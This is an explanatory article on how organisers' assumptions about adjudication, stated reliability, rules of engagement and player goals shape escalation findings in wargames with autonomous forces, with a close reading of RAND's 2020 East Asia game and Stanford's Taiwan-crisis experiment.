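# How scenario assumptions shape escalation results in wargames with autonomous forces

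## What escalation wargames with autonomous forces are

A wargame is an exercise in which people or computer models make decisions in a simulated conflict and face the consequences. Two Prussian officers devised the modern form in the 1820s, and armed forces, universities and research institutes now use it for training, planning and research. Organisers run escalation wargames to learn whether and how a crisis gets worse. In some, one or both sides have autonomous systems, which can select and engage targets without further human action once activated.

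Goldblum and Reddie, who design wargames at the University of California, Berkeley, note in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming* (2023) that there is almost no data on how artificial intelligence affects a war or a crisis. Researchers therefore rely on such games, which produce data of a sort. The quality of that data depends on what happens during the game and on what the organisers decided beforehand.

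### How a run proceeds

An invented naval case shows the steps. Two states, Blue and Red (the usual colours for one's own side and the opponent), claim the same stretch of sea. Blue has sent a ship there to repair a telephone cable, with six armed, uncrewed boats to guard it. Red's coast guard wants the ship to leave.

Play starts when five players, sitting as Blue's security cabinet, read a briefing of a few pages on the map, the forces and the president's wishes, which are to protect the repair crew, finish the job and stay out of a war. They discuss what to do, perhaps for an hour, then choose their moves from a printed menu or describe them in their own words. This team lets the boats fire by themselves on any vessel that comes within 500 metres of the repair ship. The next step, adjudication, determines what the move causes. In this game, a Red cutter crosses the 500-metre line, a boat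 opens fire and two Red sailors die. The players then read a new briefing, in which Red has sent a destroyer, and the cycle starts again.

Accounts of results usually give adjudication too little attention. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) lists four methods. In free adjudication, an umpire judges from experience whether the cutter would turn back. In rigid adjudication, a rule decides, for example that the cutter holds its course on a roll of one or two. Semi-rigid adjudication lets the umpire overrule the die, and in consensual adjudication players and umpires agree on the outcome. The same order to the same boats can therefore result in two deaths or none. The ministry warns that adjudicators can become a "dominant player", and that umpires who nudge extreme results towards the average may hide how exposed a plan is to bad luck. Goldblum and Reddie worry that control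 staff could steer play towards the result a sponsor wants.

Some wargames have no adjudication between moves. *Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) describes the International Crisis War Game, a study of cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. The adversary follows a script, and a team's actions in the first round don't affect the second. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) uses the same design for a US-China game that includes an AI-enabled weapon. In Island Intercept, by contrast, players represent both the United States and China, and an umpire uses dice to decide the results of their cyber operations.

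In a scripted game, every team faces the same second situation, so their answers are comparable. But that situation doesn't depend on what the players did earlier. The British definition of a wargame requires decisions and events to shape each other, so a fully scripted exercise barely counts as one, though researchers use the word for both scripted and unscripted games. The difference matters a great deal for escalation, because players in a scripted game can neither calm the crisis nor worsen it between moves.

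### Exploratory and experimental games

Most defence wargames are exploratory. Organisers run them once or twice, with well-informed players, to find out what might happen and what they have overlooked. Proud Prophet, a US game of 1983, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. According to Rautenbach's *Play to prevent* (2025), it helped turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control a nuclear war once it had begun. In 2004 a US Air Force game escalated out of control, surprising both its organisers and its players. This game and similar episodes in earlier large games led the Air Force to commission a study of escalation from RAND, a US research organisation, which published it as *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008).

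A game of this kind can show that an outcome is plausible but not that it is probable, a limit the UK Ministry of Defence stresses. The Ministry's best example comes from the Russian naval academy, where two captains played out a future war with Japan in 1902–03. According to the report on their game, the best way to defeat the Russian squadrons in the Far East was a surprise attack without a declaration of war. Japan attacked Port Arthur that way in February 1904. The game had identified a real danger, but nobody could have judged its likelihood from one run, and military historians have less reason to retell the games whose warnings came to nothing.

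In an experimental game, the organisers repeat one scenario many times and vary a single assumption, called the treatment, between groups of players. Goldblum and Reddie require at least one group with the treatment and one without, random assignment of players to groups, no other differences in how the groups play the game, and a design that other teams can repeat. They and their colleagues used a game called SIGNAL to compare play with and without low-yield nuclear weapons, and found some support for the view that such weapons make nuclear use more likely.

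Suppose 40 teams play the cable-ship scenario, 20 with autonomous boats and 20 with crewed boats. In every game a Blue boat sinks a Red trawler, Red demands redress, and the team must respond. Say 12 of the 20 teams with autonomous boats order a further attack, compared with 6 of the 20 with crewed boats. The gap is 30 percentage points (60% minus 30%). Its standard error, the usual measure of how far chance alone might move it, is the square root of (0.6 × 0.4 / 20) + (0.3 × 0.7 / 20), or 15 points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 1 point to 59. Even with 200 players, in teams of five, the effect could be trivial or enormous. Each response option added to the menu raises the number of games needed, as Reddie and colleagues point out.

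The trawler sank in all 40 games because the organisers decided it would. Their experiment can show how people behave after an uncrewed boat sinks a trawler. Even with more players, it could not show how often uncrewed boats would sink trawlers, which may be what a reader most wants to know.

### Who decides to fire

"Autonomous" covers several arrangements. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that international forums share no definition of the term, and that the US military sorts weapons mainly by the human operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. Blue's boats, for example, might operate in one of three ways. With a human in the loop, a boat finds a target and waits for an officer to approve each use of force. Under supervision, the boat fires by itself while an officer watches and can stop it. On auto-fire, the boat chooses the target and fires without approval.

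*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), published in the US law and policy journal Just Security, complains that people routinely conflate semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons. Wargame players whose briefing mentions only "autonomous boats" may well picture different machines. A commentary in War on the Rocks objects to any talk of a "loop" because it suggests constant oversight, which even ordinary weapons lack. On this view, the human judgment that matters comes before anyone deploys the weapon. US policy fits that view fairly well, since the Department of Defense asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean that a person approves every shot. The directive containing this wording is under review. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a June 2026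 presidential memorandum that ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year.

Rules of engagement are orders stating when forces may fire, at what, and on whose authority. They are separate from the degree of human control. Blue's cabinet could put its boats on auto-fire but only let them fire on vessels that have already shot at them. Or it could keep an officer in the loop with orders to approve fire on anything flying a Red flag. The second arrangement is probably more dangerous, even though it has more human control.

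### Accidents and misjudgments

RAND defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Escalation is often deliberate, but two other kinds matter more in the debate about autonomous weapons, and writers often confuse them.

Accidental escalation follows from an event nobody intended. For example, a Red trawler is fishing 900 metres from the repair ship, but the software on a Blue boat puts the distance at 400 metres, and the boat sinks the trawler. The Pentagon's term for this is an "unintended engagement", which means force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target, according to the 2012 version of the directive quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. RAND's historical example is from the night of 24 August 1940, when a few German bombers hit London by mistake.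 Britain bombed Berlin the following night, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately but doesn't foresee how the act will affect the other side. For example, Blue might order an autonomous boat to fire on any vessel that comes within 500 metres. A Red cutter comes that close, and the boat fires as ordered. Blue's cabinet considered the 500-metre limit ordinary self-protection, but Red's leaders regard the water as theirs and see an attack on their state. The Korean War is a historical example. When UN forces drove north in 1950, Washington considered whether China would intervene and dismissed the possibility. China did intervene, and the war continued for more than two years.

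*A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks 2023) applies both terms to autonomous weapons and argues that these weapons raise both risks. The two risks need different remedies. Better sensors might have saved the trawler but would not have saved the cutter, because the mistake there was in the order. Auto-fire also moves the deliberate decision to an earlier time. Five people had decided in general terms, perhaps days before, and nobody made a separate decision that afternoon to shoot at the cutter.

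Real crises mix accidental and deliberate escalation. Red may mistake the accidental sinking of the trawler for a deliberate attack and respond with one of its own. Even then, somebody has to choose that response. *Wars Are Not Accidents*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, argues that incidents can push a crisis upward but that few wars have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. If that is right, a game that jumps straight from a misfire to open war leaves out the policymakers' decision, the step at which most real incidents stop.

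### Three things that people call escalation

Analysts use "escalation" for three different measurements. The first is authorisation, which is how much force the players permit before an incident, through the rules of engagement and the level of human control. The second is response, which is the severity of what they order after one, from an apology to a missile strike. The third is the ending, which is the state of the simulated crisis when the organisers end the game. Proud Prophet is famous for its ending. Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano's seminar game on cyber conflict, which Reddie and colleagues discuss, scores whether each player's response is escalatory.

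None of these is a clean measure. Authorisation is arguably not escalation by the RAND definition, since Red may never learn what Blue's boats have permission to do. It is closer to taking a risk. Responses have to be ranked by severity, and it is often unclear which of two different acts is more severe, such as sinking an empty boat or blacking out a port. The ending depends on the opponent, the umpire, the dice and the script as well as the players, so it is the measure furthest removed from the players' choices, although it looks the most solid.

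Three teams playing the cable-ship scenario under different organisers show how much the measures can differ. Team C faces an inject, an event that organisers introduce regardless of what the players chose.

| Team | Authorisation | Response | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | High: auto-fire within 500 metres | None needed: the die turns the cutter back | Low: Blue finishes the repair and sails home |
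| B | Low: human in the loop, return fire only | High: after a cutter rams a boat, the team orders a strike on its base | Low: the umpire playing Red offers talks |
| C | Low: guns locked | Low: an inject has the president unlock the guns and a boat sink a trawler; the team apologises and offers compensation | High: a scripted Red shells the repair ship and war follows |

Team A took the greatest risk with its boats, but a lucky die roll spared it the consequences. Team B was the most violent, though its autonomous boats never fired. Team C chose restraint both times it had a choice, yet only its game ended in war. An analyst who looked only at how each game ended would treat Team C's as evidence that autonomous boats are dangerous, even though the organisers wrote the misfire and the shelling into the scenario.

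Published claims are seldom this detailed. Sacks writes that recent wargames have demonstrated that autonomous systems read signals less well than people do, and that the way they are programmed makes them more likely to escalate. A reader cannot tell from this whether the players gave the machines too much freedom or retaliated too strongly after an incident, or whether an umpire decided that the machines would misread a signal. Each would call for a different remedy, and the last might call for none. When analysts report that autonomy escalated a crisis, readers therefore need to know how much of the escalation came from the players' decisions and how much from what the organisers had fixed before play began.

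## Listing what a wargame assumed

The way to find out is to write down everything the organisers settled before the players made a decision. For a game with autonomous forces, eight entries cover most of what matters:

- Stated reliability: how often the system fails or picks a wrong target, and what the players heard about that.
- Rules of engagement: when the forces may fire at the start, and whether the players can change those orders.
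- Who has autonomy: one side, both or neither, and in which weapons or staff functions.
- Starting point: peace, a standoff or a war already under way.
- How errors arise: from a die, an umpire's judgement or an inject, or not at all.
- The opponent: live players, an umpire or a script.
- The players' goals: what the briefing tells each side to want.
- Adjudication: who or what decides the results of the moves.

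Each entry then needs a mark of "varied", "constant" or "unstated". "Varied" means the organisers deliberately gave different groups different values, which makes the entry a treatment. "Constant" means every group got the same value, and "unstated" means a reader can't tell from the published account. In the 40-team cable-ship game, for example, the choice between crewed and autonomous boats would be marked "varied", and the sinking of the trawler "constant".

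Unstated assumptions cause more trouble than those held constant, because someone has to fill in the missing values. Five players who are told nothing about their boats' accuracy will each assume a value, and those values may differ.

If the organisers let teams put their boats on auto-fire, that option belongs on the list of assumptions. A team's choice to use it is a move, and so part of the result, like any other choice the players make. The two are easy to confuse in games about autonomy, where players may change the settings as they go.

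The list should include the players' goals, because they may affect whether a game escalates. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame in which AI models played out a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states. While both sides set their own aims, the models found ways out of the crisis, even after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. In a third version, the organisers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were used. A reader who had seen only that version might well have blamed the models. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they offer the effect of goals as a hypothesis.

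The assumptions an account lists depend partly on the game's purpose. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, studied how robotic combat vehicles would fare in small ground battles. They rewrote the rules and engagement statistics of a commercial tabletop game, so they had to specify how the vehicles performed. A game about deterrence needs other information, such as what each government wants and fears. Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, warns analysts against reusing combat games to study deterrence or escalation control, because the two subjects need such different information that one game can hardly treat both rigorously. The governments' goals are therefore worth checking first if the game was about combat, and the reliability of the autonomous systems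 if it was about politics.

### The set-up of RAND's 2020 game

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) is a good report to practise on because a complicated game produced its one-line main finding, that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation.

Yuna Wong, the lead author, described the game's premises in RAND's interview *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China is the dominant power in a future East Asia. The United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance against it, and all of them have autonomous systems and artificial intelligence. The question was whether a crisis can escalate at machine speed if machines make decisions at that speed. Fukuda (2020) retells the play move by move in an article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank.

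The marks below are based on Wong's interview, Fukuda's article and RAND's summary. "Unstated" means none of the three covers the point. Readers who have the full report can check those rows against its game chapter, on pages 39 to 58.

| Assumption | Mark | What the summaries contain |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reliability | Unstated | No error rate for any system |
| Rules of engagement | Unstated | Players could change autonomy settings; their orders on when to fire are missing |
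| Who has autonomy | Constant | Every side |
| Starting point | Constant | China already dominant, no shots fired |
| How errors arise | Unstated | No misfire occurs, and the source of the AI's orders is unclear |
| Opponent | Constant | China responds to the other side's moves, so probably live players |
| Players' goals | Constant | China wants to impose its will on the region; the others want to balance against it |
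| Adjudication | Unstated | Only the results of the moves |

RAND played only one game, so no row could be marked "varied". The row on autonomy does not show a difference between the sides. According to Fukuda, China left many decisions to AI but had crews aboard its vessels, while Japan and the United States kept people in charge of largely uncrewed forces.

### The play, move by move

At each step, the crisis could have escalated because machines acted faster than people could follow, because one side misread a machine's move, or because a person chose to escalate. Burgess Laird, a contributor to the report, describes what to expect from the first two in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). Fast weapons may make a government so afraid of a sudden, crippling attack that it strikes first. Once fighting has begun, events may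 move faster than political decisions, leaving leaders no time to exchange signals or look for a way out. Laird also expects machines to misread people. If an enemy eases off to show restraint, a weapon programmed to exploit every tactical opening may attack during the lull.

Play began when China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, the central AI system that supported Chinese decisions. The attack had little effect because China's carriers weren't very modern. Fukuda's account suggests that people chose to launch the attack, since humans made most of the American side's decisions. But its small effect depended on how modern the carriers were, which seems to have been part of the scenario. If the carrier had relied heavily on Laoshi, the attack might have given China a much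 bigger grievance on the first move.

Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set the missile defences on their warships to fully autonomous. China only watched, so the exercise didn't escalate the crisis.

It does bear on another RAND finding, that players put their systems on different autonomy settings to signal resolve and commitment. By openly switching a weapon to autonomous operation, Sacks explains, a side shows its opponent that no nervous official will hold back the shot if the opponent crosses a certain line. For the threat to work as a reliable tripwire, he adds, the weapon must behave predictably and the opponent must know that it will.

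RAND's finding concerns the players who sent the signal. It is much harder to tell from China's muted reaction how the Chinese players received it. They may have understood and respected the message, missed it, or decided that missile defences hardly matter to a country that isn't about to launch missiles. Any deterrent effect was temporary, because China later attacked the fleets around those same islands.

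China then declared a limited blockade of Japan, and its AI directed one destroyer to blockade one port. The move bewildered the Americans, who saw no point in it, and the blockade failed.

This is the clearest case of people misreading a machine's move, the reverse of the confusion Laird describes. Fukuda blames much of the later escalation on this misunderstanding, and he may be right, since an American team that recognised the move as a limited warning might have looked for a deal. But he reports no American retaliation at this point, and the crisis grew because of what China did after the blockade failed.

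Speed explains little here because Laoshi was a battlefield decision-support system, and in a scheme that Fukuda takes from the RAND report, such systems generally work slowly enough for people to cooperate with them. It would help more to know who wrote the destroyer's orders. If a designer or an umpire invented an odd instruction to represent an alien way of thinking, the American players' bewilderment was at least partly an assumption of the game.

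After the failure, China took a harder line and began unrestricted submarine operations. It used AI and ship-based drones to keep Japanese civilian vessels in port, and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship in the process. The harder line seems to have been a human decision. The sinking is one of the two best candidates for escalation at machine speed, because an AI may have picked the ship and attacked before anyone could object. It is equally possible that a Chinese player approved the attack.

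Japan and the United States sent anti-submarine forces, and China shot down their uncrewed autonomous aircraft. This is the other candidate, and it is equally unclear who or what gave the order. Fukuda suggests that China's attacks may have seemed low-risk because nobody was aboard the targets. If so, the Chinese side misjudged how much its opponents would tolerate, which would make the escalation inadvertent, as RAND says it was. But a slow, fully crewed navy could have made the same mistake.

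The allies then decided that China's behaviour was unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. Before play, the team had speculated that nobody would care much if robots destroyed each other. The first deaths "really raised the temperature", according to Wong, and the game was different afterwards. People chose to sink the submarine after they had lost a ship and aircraft, and nothing in Fukuda's account suggests that a machine made the decision.

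China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the Japanese and American fleets. The missile defences engaged, but the fleets took some damage and casualties and withdrew out of range. China declared victory and the game stopped there, though the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next. The missile attack doesn't fit the fear of a crippling first strike that Laird describes, since China was avenging a loss it had already suffered. The missile defences are the only systems that Fukuda reports anyone switching to fully autonomous, and they are not known to have fired at anything except incoming missiles.

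### Whether speed caused the escalation

On this evidence, machine speed may have mattered when China sank the cargo ship and shot down the aircraft. Human decisions account for the cyberattack, the harder line after the blockade, the sinking of the submarine and probably the missile attack.

That is a weaker case for speed than RAND's wording suggests. Wong goes further in her interview and says that the machines escalated in ways that people didn't expect and "couldn't manage". She ran the game, so her judgement deserves some weight. Fukuda condensed about twenty pages into seven short paragraphs, and he could easily have reduced a burst of fighting between drones and aircraft to half a sentence. But his sequence also includes pauses. China reconsidered its approach after the blockade failed, and the allies put up with two attacks before they killed anyone. Leaders who couldn't keep up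 with events would not normally have that much time.

In any wargame played around a table, players need minutes or hours to decide on a move, while an autonomous weapon may need a fraction of a second. Players cannot experience this difference, so the organisers have to represent it, for example with a rule that the machines on both sides exchange fire twice before the players may step in. Under such a rule the crisis will sometimes get worse before anyone can stop it, and how often depends on what the organisers let the machines do in those two exchanges. A different number of exchanges could produce a different finding about how speed affects escalation.

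RAND's broader statement fits what happened in the game better. It attributes the risk of inadvertent escalation to several things besides speed: machine decisions differ from human understanding, many countries are willing to use autonomous systems, and nobody has much experience with them. The one-ship blockade is an example of the first. Slower weapons, or a pause before firing, would not have helped the American players make sense of that destroyer, though a reader who remembers only the line about speed might conclude that either would solve the problem.

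### What a single game can establish

RAND's players went from a cyberattack to a missile attack on two fleets through steps that, Fukuda writes, neither side had predicted, so such a path is at least plausible. A single game can also disprove a sweeping claim. Anyone who believed that a war between machines must stay bloodless would have to explain why, in the players' view, this one did not. Wong defends such games by citing a remark by Thomas Schelling, the Nobel laureate who ran wargames at RAND, that no matter how intelligent people are, they can't list things that haven't occurred to them.

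The game can't show that autonomy made the crisis worse. For that, RAND would have needed other teams to play the same crisis with crewed ships and human decisions throughout. Those teams might have done better, because the Americans would have understood an ordinary blockade, or worse, with sailors dying on the second move instead of the fifth or sixth. Germany's unrestricted submarine campaign, in which every vessel had a crew, helped bring the United States into the First World War.

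The uncrewed systems in RAND's game may even have slowed escalation. Lin-Greenberg (2022) argues in *Wargame of Drones* that drones limit escalation in ways that crewed aircraft can't. He tested this by putting national security professionals through crises in which the aircraft shot down was either a drone or crewed. If he is right, the allies in RAND's game might have hit back sooner had the cargo ship or the aircraft carried people. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* also compared groups, in a 2023 randomised trial that varied how much players knew about a rival's use of AI. RAND ran a single game with no comparison group, so its players' reactions to uncrewed losses could mean either that the losses provoked them or that they held back for two moves.

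RAND calls its report exploratory and an "initial examination", and it recommends games on further scenarios. League and Dawson complain that most of the games they have reviewed that were described as analytic, their word for experimental, lack sufficient control runs. That is a fair criticism when a game's designers claim to have measured something. RAND made no such claim and never presented its game as an experiment, so the game should be judged less harshly on this point.

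The wording of the individual findings deserves more attention than the label on the report. RAND writes that crewed systems "may be" better for deterrence than uncrewed ones, which is about as strong a claim as one game can support. On speed, it writes that autonomous systems "did lead to inadvertent escalation in the wargame". The last three words limit the claim to a single game, and they are the words people are most likely to drop when quoting it. Even with them, the sentence makes a causal claim, because it implies that slower systems would have led to a different outcome.

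A more careful version would include the assumptions. Suppose that China dominates East Asia and sets out to impose its will there, and that every side has autonomous systems. Suppose also that China lets AI direct much of its campaign while its submarines carry crews, that its opponents do roughly the reverse, and that machines can act before people intervene. Then Chinese attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft can provoke a lethal response that China did not foresee, and the crisis can grow into a missile attack on two fleets. This version still leaves out the reliability of the machines, their rules of engagement, the source of their errors and the method of adjudication. A different assumption about any of these could change how the crisis ends.

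## Stated reliability of the autonomous system

Lamparth and colleagues at Stanford University tested the effect of one of these missing assumptions, the reliability of the machines. They recruited 214 people with backgrounds in the armed forces, intelligence, government or academia, put them into 48 teams, and gave the teams different figures for the accuracy of an AI-enabled weapon. The figures had no detectable effect on the teams' decisions.

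That sounds like evidence that better machines would not make a crisis any safer. The game didn't test that, and its set-up explains why.

### The crisis near Taiwan

The game takes place in 2026. The United States announces a large package of missiles and artillery for Taiwan, which would require up to 1,000 American advisers on the island. China responds with exercises that look like a rehearsal for an invasion, and the United States sends a carrier strike group towards the Taiwan Strait. Chinese coast guard ships order the group to leave. Chinese maritime militia boats cut in close to American warships, and Chinese fighters lock their missile systems onto American ships and aircraft. Militiamen fire light weapons at a US helicopter without hurting anyone. The American commander holds fire, but the crews are overworked and cannot keep up with all the boats and aircraft around them.

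Each team acts as a committee of deputy cabinet officials advising the president, whose priorities are, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis. The commander wants permission to switch on a new system that links all the group's shipboard defences, tells friend from foe and decides which targets to engage first. The system has passed every required test, but nobody has used it in a crisis. It can run with a human in the loop or fully autonomously. According to the briefing, full autonomy raises combat effectiveness by 25 to 30% because the system engages targets faster.

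Each team read a single sentence about the system's accuracy, which said that extensive testing had found it to assess threats correctly with either 70–85% or 95–99% accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues also varied the crew's training. In the weaker version, everyone aboard had taken a computer-based course, but only some had hands-on practice, and the safety evaluation was done in simulation. In the stronger version, the crew was well trained and the evaluation had included high-stress conditions very similar to those in the strait. Each team received one of the four combinations at random, so each combination had about a dozen teams if the split was even.

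The teams then chose as many as they liked from seven orders, which ranged from firing on any Chinese vessel close to the group to holding fire at all costs. Three of the orders concerned control of the weapons: full human control, AI target selection with a person firing, and auto-fire.

For the human teams, the results table lists "No Effect" under both accuracy and crew training. It doesn't give the share of teams that chose auto-fire at each accuracy level, so the two groups may have been nearly identical or just too close to separate statistically. Anyone can check this, because Lamparth and colleagues have posted their data and code online, apart from details that could identify players.

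Anyone studying how stated reliability affects teams' decisions should look at the individual orders, because the paper's aggressiveness score counts auto-fire, AI targeting with a human trigger and full human control as equally aggressive. A team that switched from auto-fire to human control because it read a stated reliability of 70–85% would get the same score as a team that left auto-fire on.

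### Belief in a machine and the machine itself

The accuracy treatment tests only how the system's stated accuracy affects what the teams authorised. A clear gap between the groups would have shown that advisers give a machine more freedom when they believe it is more accurate. That finding would be useful because real officials will also have to base their decisions on a test report.

The treatment cannot show whether a more reliable system causes less escalation. Such a system would make a crisis safer mainly by making fewer mistakes, but the organisers scripted the same mistake for every team, as with the trawler in the 40-team cable-ship game. In the second move, the president had put the system on auto-fire regardless of the team's recommendation, and it killed Chinese militiamen.

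The accuracy figure might still have affected what the teams did afterwards. Officials who had believed the system was nearly perfect might treat the deaths as a freak event and apologise, or they might worry that Beijing would never accept that such a good system had misfired. Lamparth and colleagues link the accuracy treatment to the orders in the first move, so its effect on later decisions remains an open question.

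### How many errors to expect

An accuracy figure is of little use without an estimate of how many errors to expect, which depends on how many decisions the system has to make. The briefing never gives this estimate. It mentions "hundreds of incidents" over three days only in the second move, after the teams have chosen their orders.

Suppose the system assesses 300 incidents over three days, once each, and every assessment has the same independent chance of being wrong. At 99% accuracy, the expected number of errors is 3, and the chance of at least one is about 95% (1 − 0.99^300). The expected number rises to 15 at 95% accuracy, 45 at 85%, and 90 at 70%. At any of those three levels, at least one error is practically certain.

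The system would need an accuracy of about 99.98%, or one error in roughly 5,850 assessments, to reduce the chance of an error over the three days to 5%. That accuracy is far higher than any figure the players read.

Real errors are rarely independent. A system that misreads one fishing boat will probably misread the two beside it. If the 300 assessments came in 100 groups of three, and each group was either all right or all wrong, a 99% system would still make 3 errors on average, but the chance of at least one would fall to about 63%. Clustering makes an error-free run more likely, but it also means that when errors do occur, there are usually more of them.

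The effect of the treatment should therefore have depended on how many errors a team would tolerate. A team that wanted no errors had reason to distrust both systems, but one that would tolerate a few should have strongly preferred the better system, which would make 3 to 15 errors where the other would make 45 to 90.

### False alarms and missed threats

Some of those errors would never hurt a Chinese sailor. An accuracy figure does not distinguish false alarms, in which the system treats a harmless boat as a threat, from missed threats, in which it treats an attacker as harmless.

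Say that 10 of the 300 incidents are real attacks and the other 290 are harassment. Three very different systems could then have the same accuracy:

| System | Attacks detected | Attacks missed | Harmless targets fired on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never fires | 0 | 10 | 0 | 96.7% |
| Fires reluctantly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 96.7% |
| Fires readily | 10 | 0 | 10 | 96.7% |

All three systems fall within the 95–99% range, including the one that does nothing. For the system that fires most readily, half of the targets it fires on are harmless.

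The general relation is short. Let *p* be the share of incidents that are real attacks, *s* the share of attacks that the system detects, and *f* the share of harmless cases in which it raises a false alarm. Then

accuracy = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*).

On auto-fire, the expected number of wrongful firings in 300 incidents is 300 × (1 − *p*) × *f*. A player who knows both the accuracy and *p* still cannot work out *f*, because they have one equation with two unknowns.

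A system's accuracy score also depends on the mix of cases in the test. Suppose a test has equal numbers of attacks and harmless approaches, and the system detects 99% of attacks but raises a false alarm in 9% of harmless approaches. It would score 95%. In a strait where 290 of 300 incidents are harmless, the same system would raise about 26 false alarms and be right only 91% of the time.

A false alarm kills people on the other side and can start accidental escalation, while a missed threat kills the ship's own sailors, whose government may then retaliate deliberately. Because the president in the Stanford game ranks protecting American lives first and avoiding escalation last, a team could reasonably prefer the system that fires readily, even though it is the most likely of the three to kill fishermen.

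Human operators sometimes catch a machine's errors and sometimes add their own. *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026) describes how, in 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a computer warning of an American missile launch to be false and did not alert his superiors. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the opposite case, in which the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after the crew overrode a combat system that had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. A test of the combat system alone would have counted this case as a success, because the error was the crew's.

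A more useful briefing would state the false-alarm rate, the miss rate and the expected number of encounters, or combine them into a forecast, such as "on auto-fire, expect this system to fire on a harmless boat about once a day". It would also give the same figures for the overworked human crews. The Stanford players never learned how accurate those crews were, so a team told that the system was 70–85% accurate could not know whether it was worse than the crews it would replace.

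### Why the figure made no difference

The players may have ignored the statement about the system's reliability, which was one sentence in a long slide briefing, next to lists of Chinese army groups and American fighter squadrons. Every team also read that the system had passed all its tests and raised combat effectiveness by 25 to 30%, and those reassurances may have distracted players from the one item that varied.

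Such information did affect military participants in another experiment, though. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, a series of aircraft to identify as friendly or hostile. The cadets had seven or ten seconds for each, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. They changed it 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained, compared with 4.6% when the adviser was described as still undergoing testing. The difference is statistically clear, though it combines the results for AI and human advisers. The cadets worked alone and saw the description right beside the advice, so they had a much better chance of noticing it than the Stanford teams did.

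The simplest check is to ask players after the game what reliability figure they read. The survey that Lamparth and colleagues describe covers expertise, age, gender and education. A designer could borrow better questions from *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), in which people play a game with two AI advisers. After each game, players say in a questionnaire whether an adviser made a completely wrong suggestion with high confidence, and one possible answer is that they weren't paying attention to the confidence levels.

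Players may also have noticed the figure but not believed it. They had some grounds for doubt, since the system had never faced a crisis. Kuntz (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence And War* that the US Department of Defense lacks the tools to predict how accurate and robust its algorithms will be. An official who shares that view would discount any test score.

Experiments with soldiers suggest the same. "Black Box Warfare", a study whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), had 2,015 Israeli military personnel make targeting decisions with a replica of a real AI system. The researchers had reason to expect too much trust in the system but found strong aversion to it, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage. Showing the reasons behind a recommendation reduced the aversion. Kahn's cadets also rejected correct AI advice in 44.4%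 of the easier trials analysed and followed wrong advice in only 3.9%. These figures may overstate their distrust, because cadets who kept their first answer may simply have been confident in it.

The organisers could detect disbelief by asking each player to estimate how many mistakes the system would make in the strait. Players who had read 95–99% but expected dozens of mistakes in 300 incidents would be discounting the test. Players who expected a handful and still refused auto-fire would have accepted the figure but judged it too low.

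The last possibility, that both ranges were inadequate, has some anecdotal support. Keating (2026), in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, describes playing a version of the game in autumn 2025 at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford. This time the players took the role of Chinese military leaders, and their system had reached "only 95 percent accuracy in tests". The word "only" suggests that Keating considered this figure low. His group switched the system on but insisted on giving the final order to fire, and every other group also kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became. If 95% is too low for auto-fire, 70–85% is too low as well, and the two groups in the 2024 experiment would have similar results. However, Keating mentions no group with a different figure, and players who distrusted the test would have made the same choice.

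The posted data could help here. If hardly any team chose auto-fire at either accuracy level, the figures were probably too low or not credible. If about half the teams chose it at both levels, players probably ignored the figure or thought even 70–85% acceptable for a fleet whose crews couldn't keep up. Asking players directly what minimum accuracy they would accept would narrow down the explanation further. The questionnaire in *Biased Error Attribution* includes a similar question about what confidence level is enough to rely on the AI, with the options 50%, 70%, 90%, 100%, or none, because the player will always evaluate the decision. For a weapon, the scale would need more steps above 99%. Researchers could also add a group whose briefing puts accuracy at 99.99%. If those teams chose auto-fire, the earlier figures were too low.

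Finally, the sample may have been too small. Each accuracy level had about 24 teams if the split was even, and with so few teams, only a large difference is likely to reach statistical significance. A difference as small as the cadets' 3.9 points, which Kahn and colleagues found using more than 2,000 individual decisions, would have gone undetected.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports on the same aircraft task with 9,000 civilian adults in nine countries, and there describing the adviser as more or less competent did have an effect. When Kahn and colleagues limited the analysis to the 702 people who matched the cadets in age and education, the rates were 11.7% and 11.4%, and the difference was no longer significant. This may be because young, educated people care less about the description, or only because the sample was smaller.

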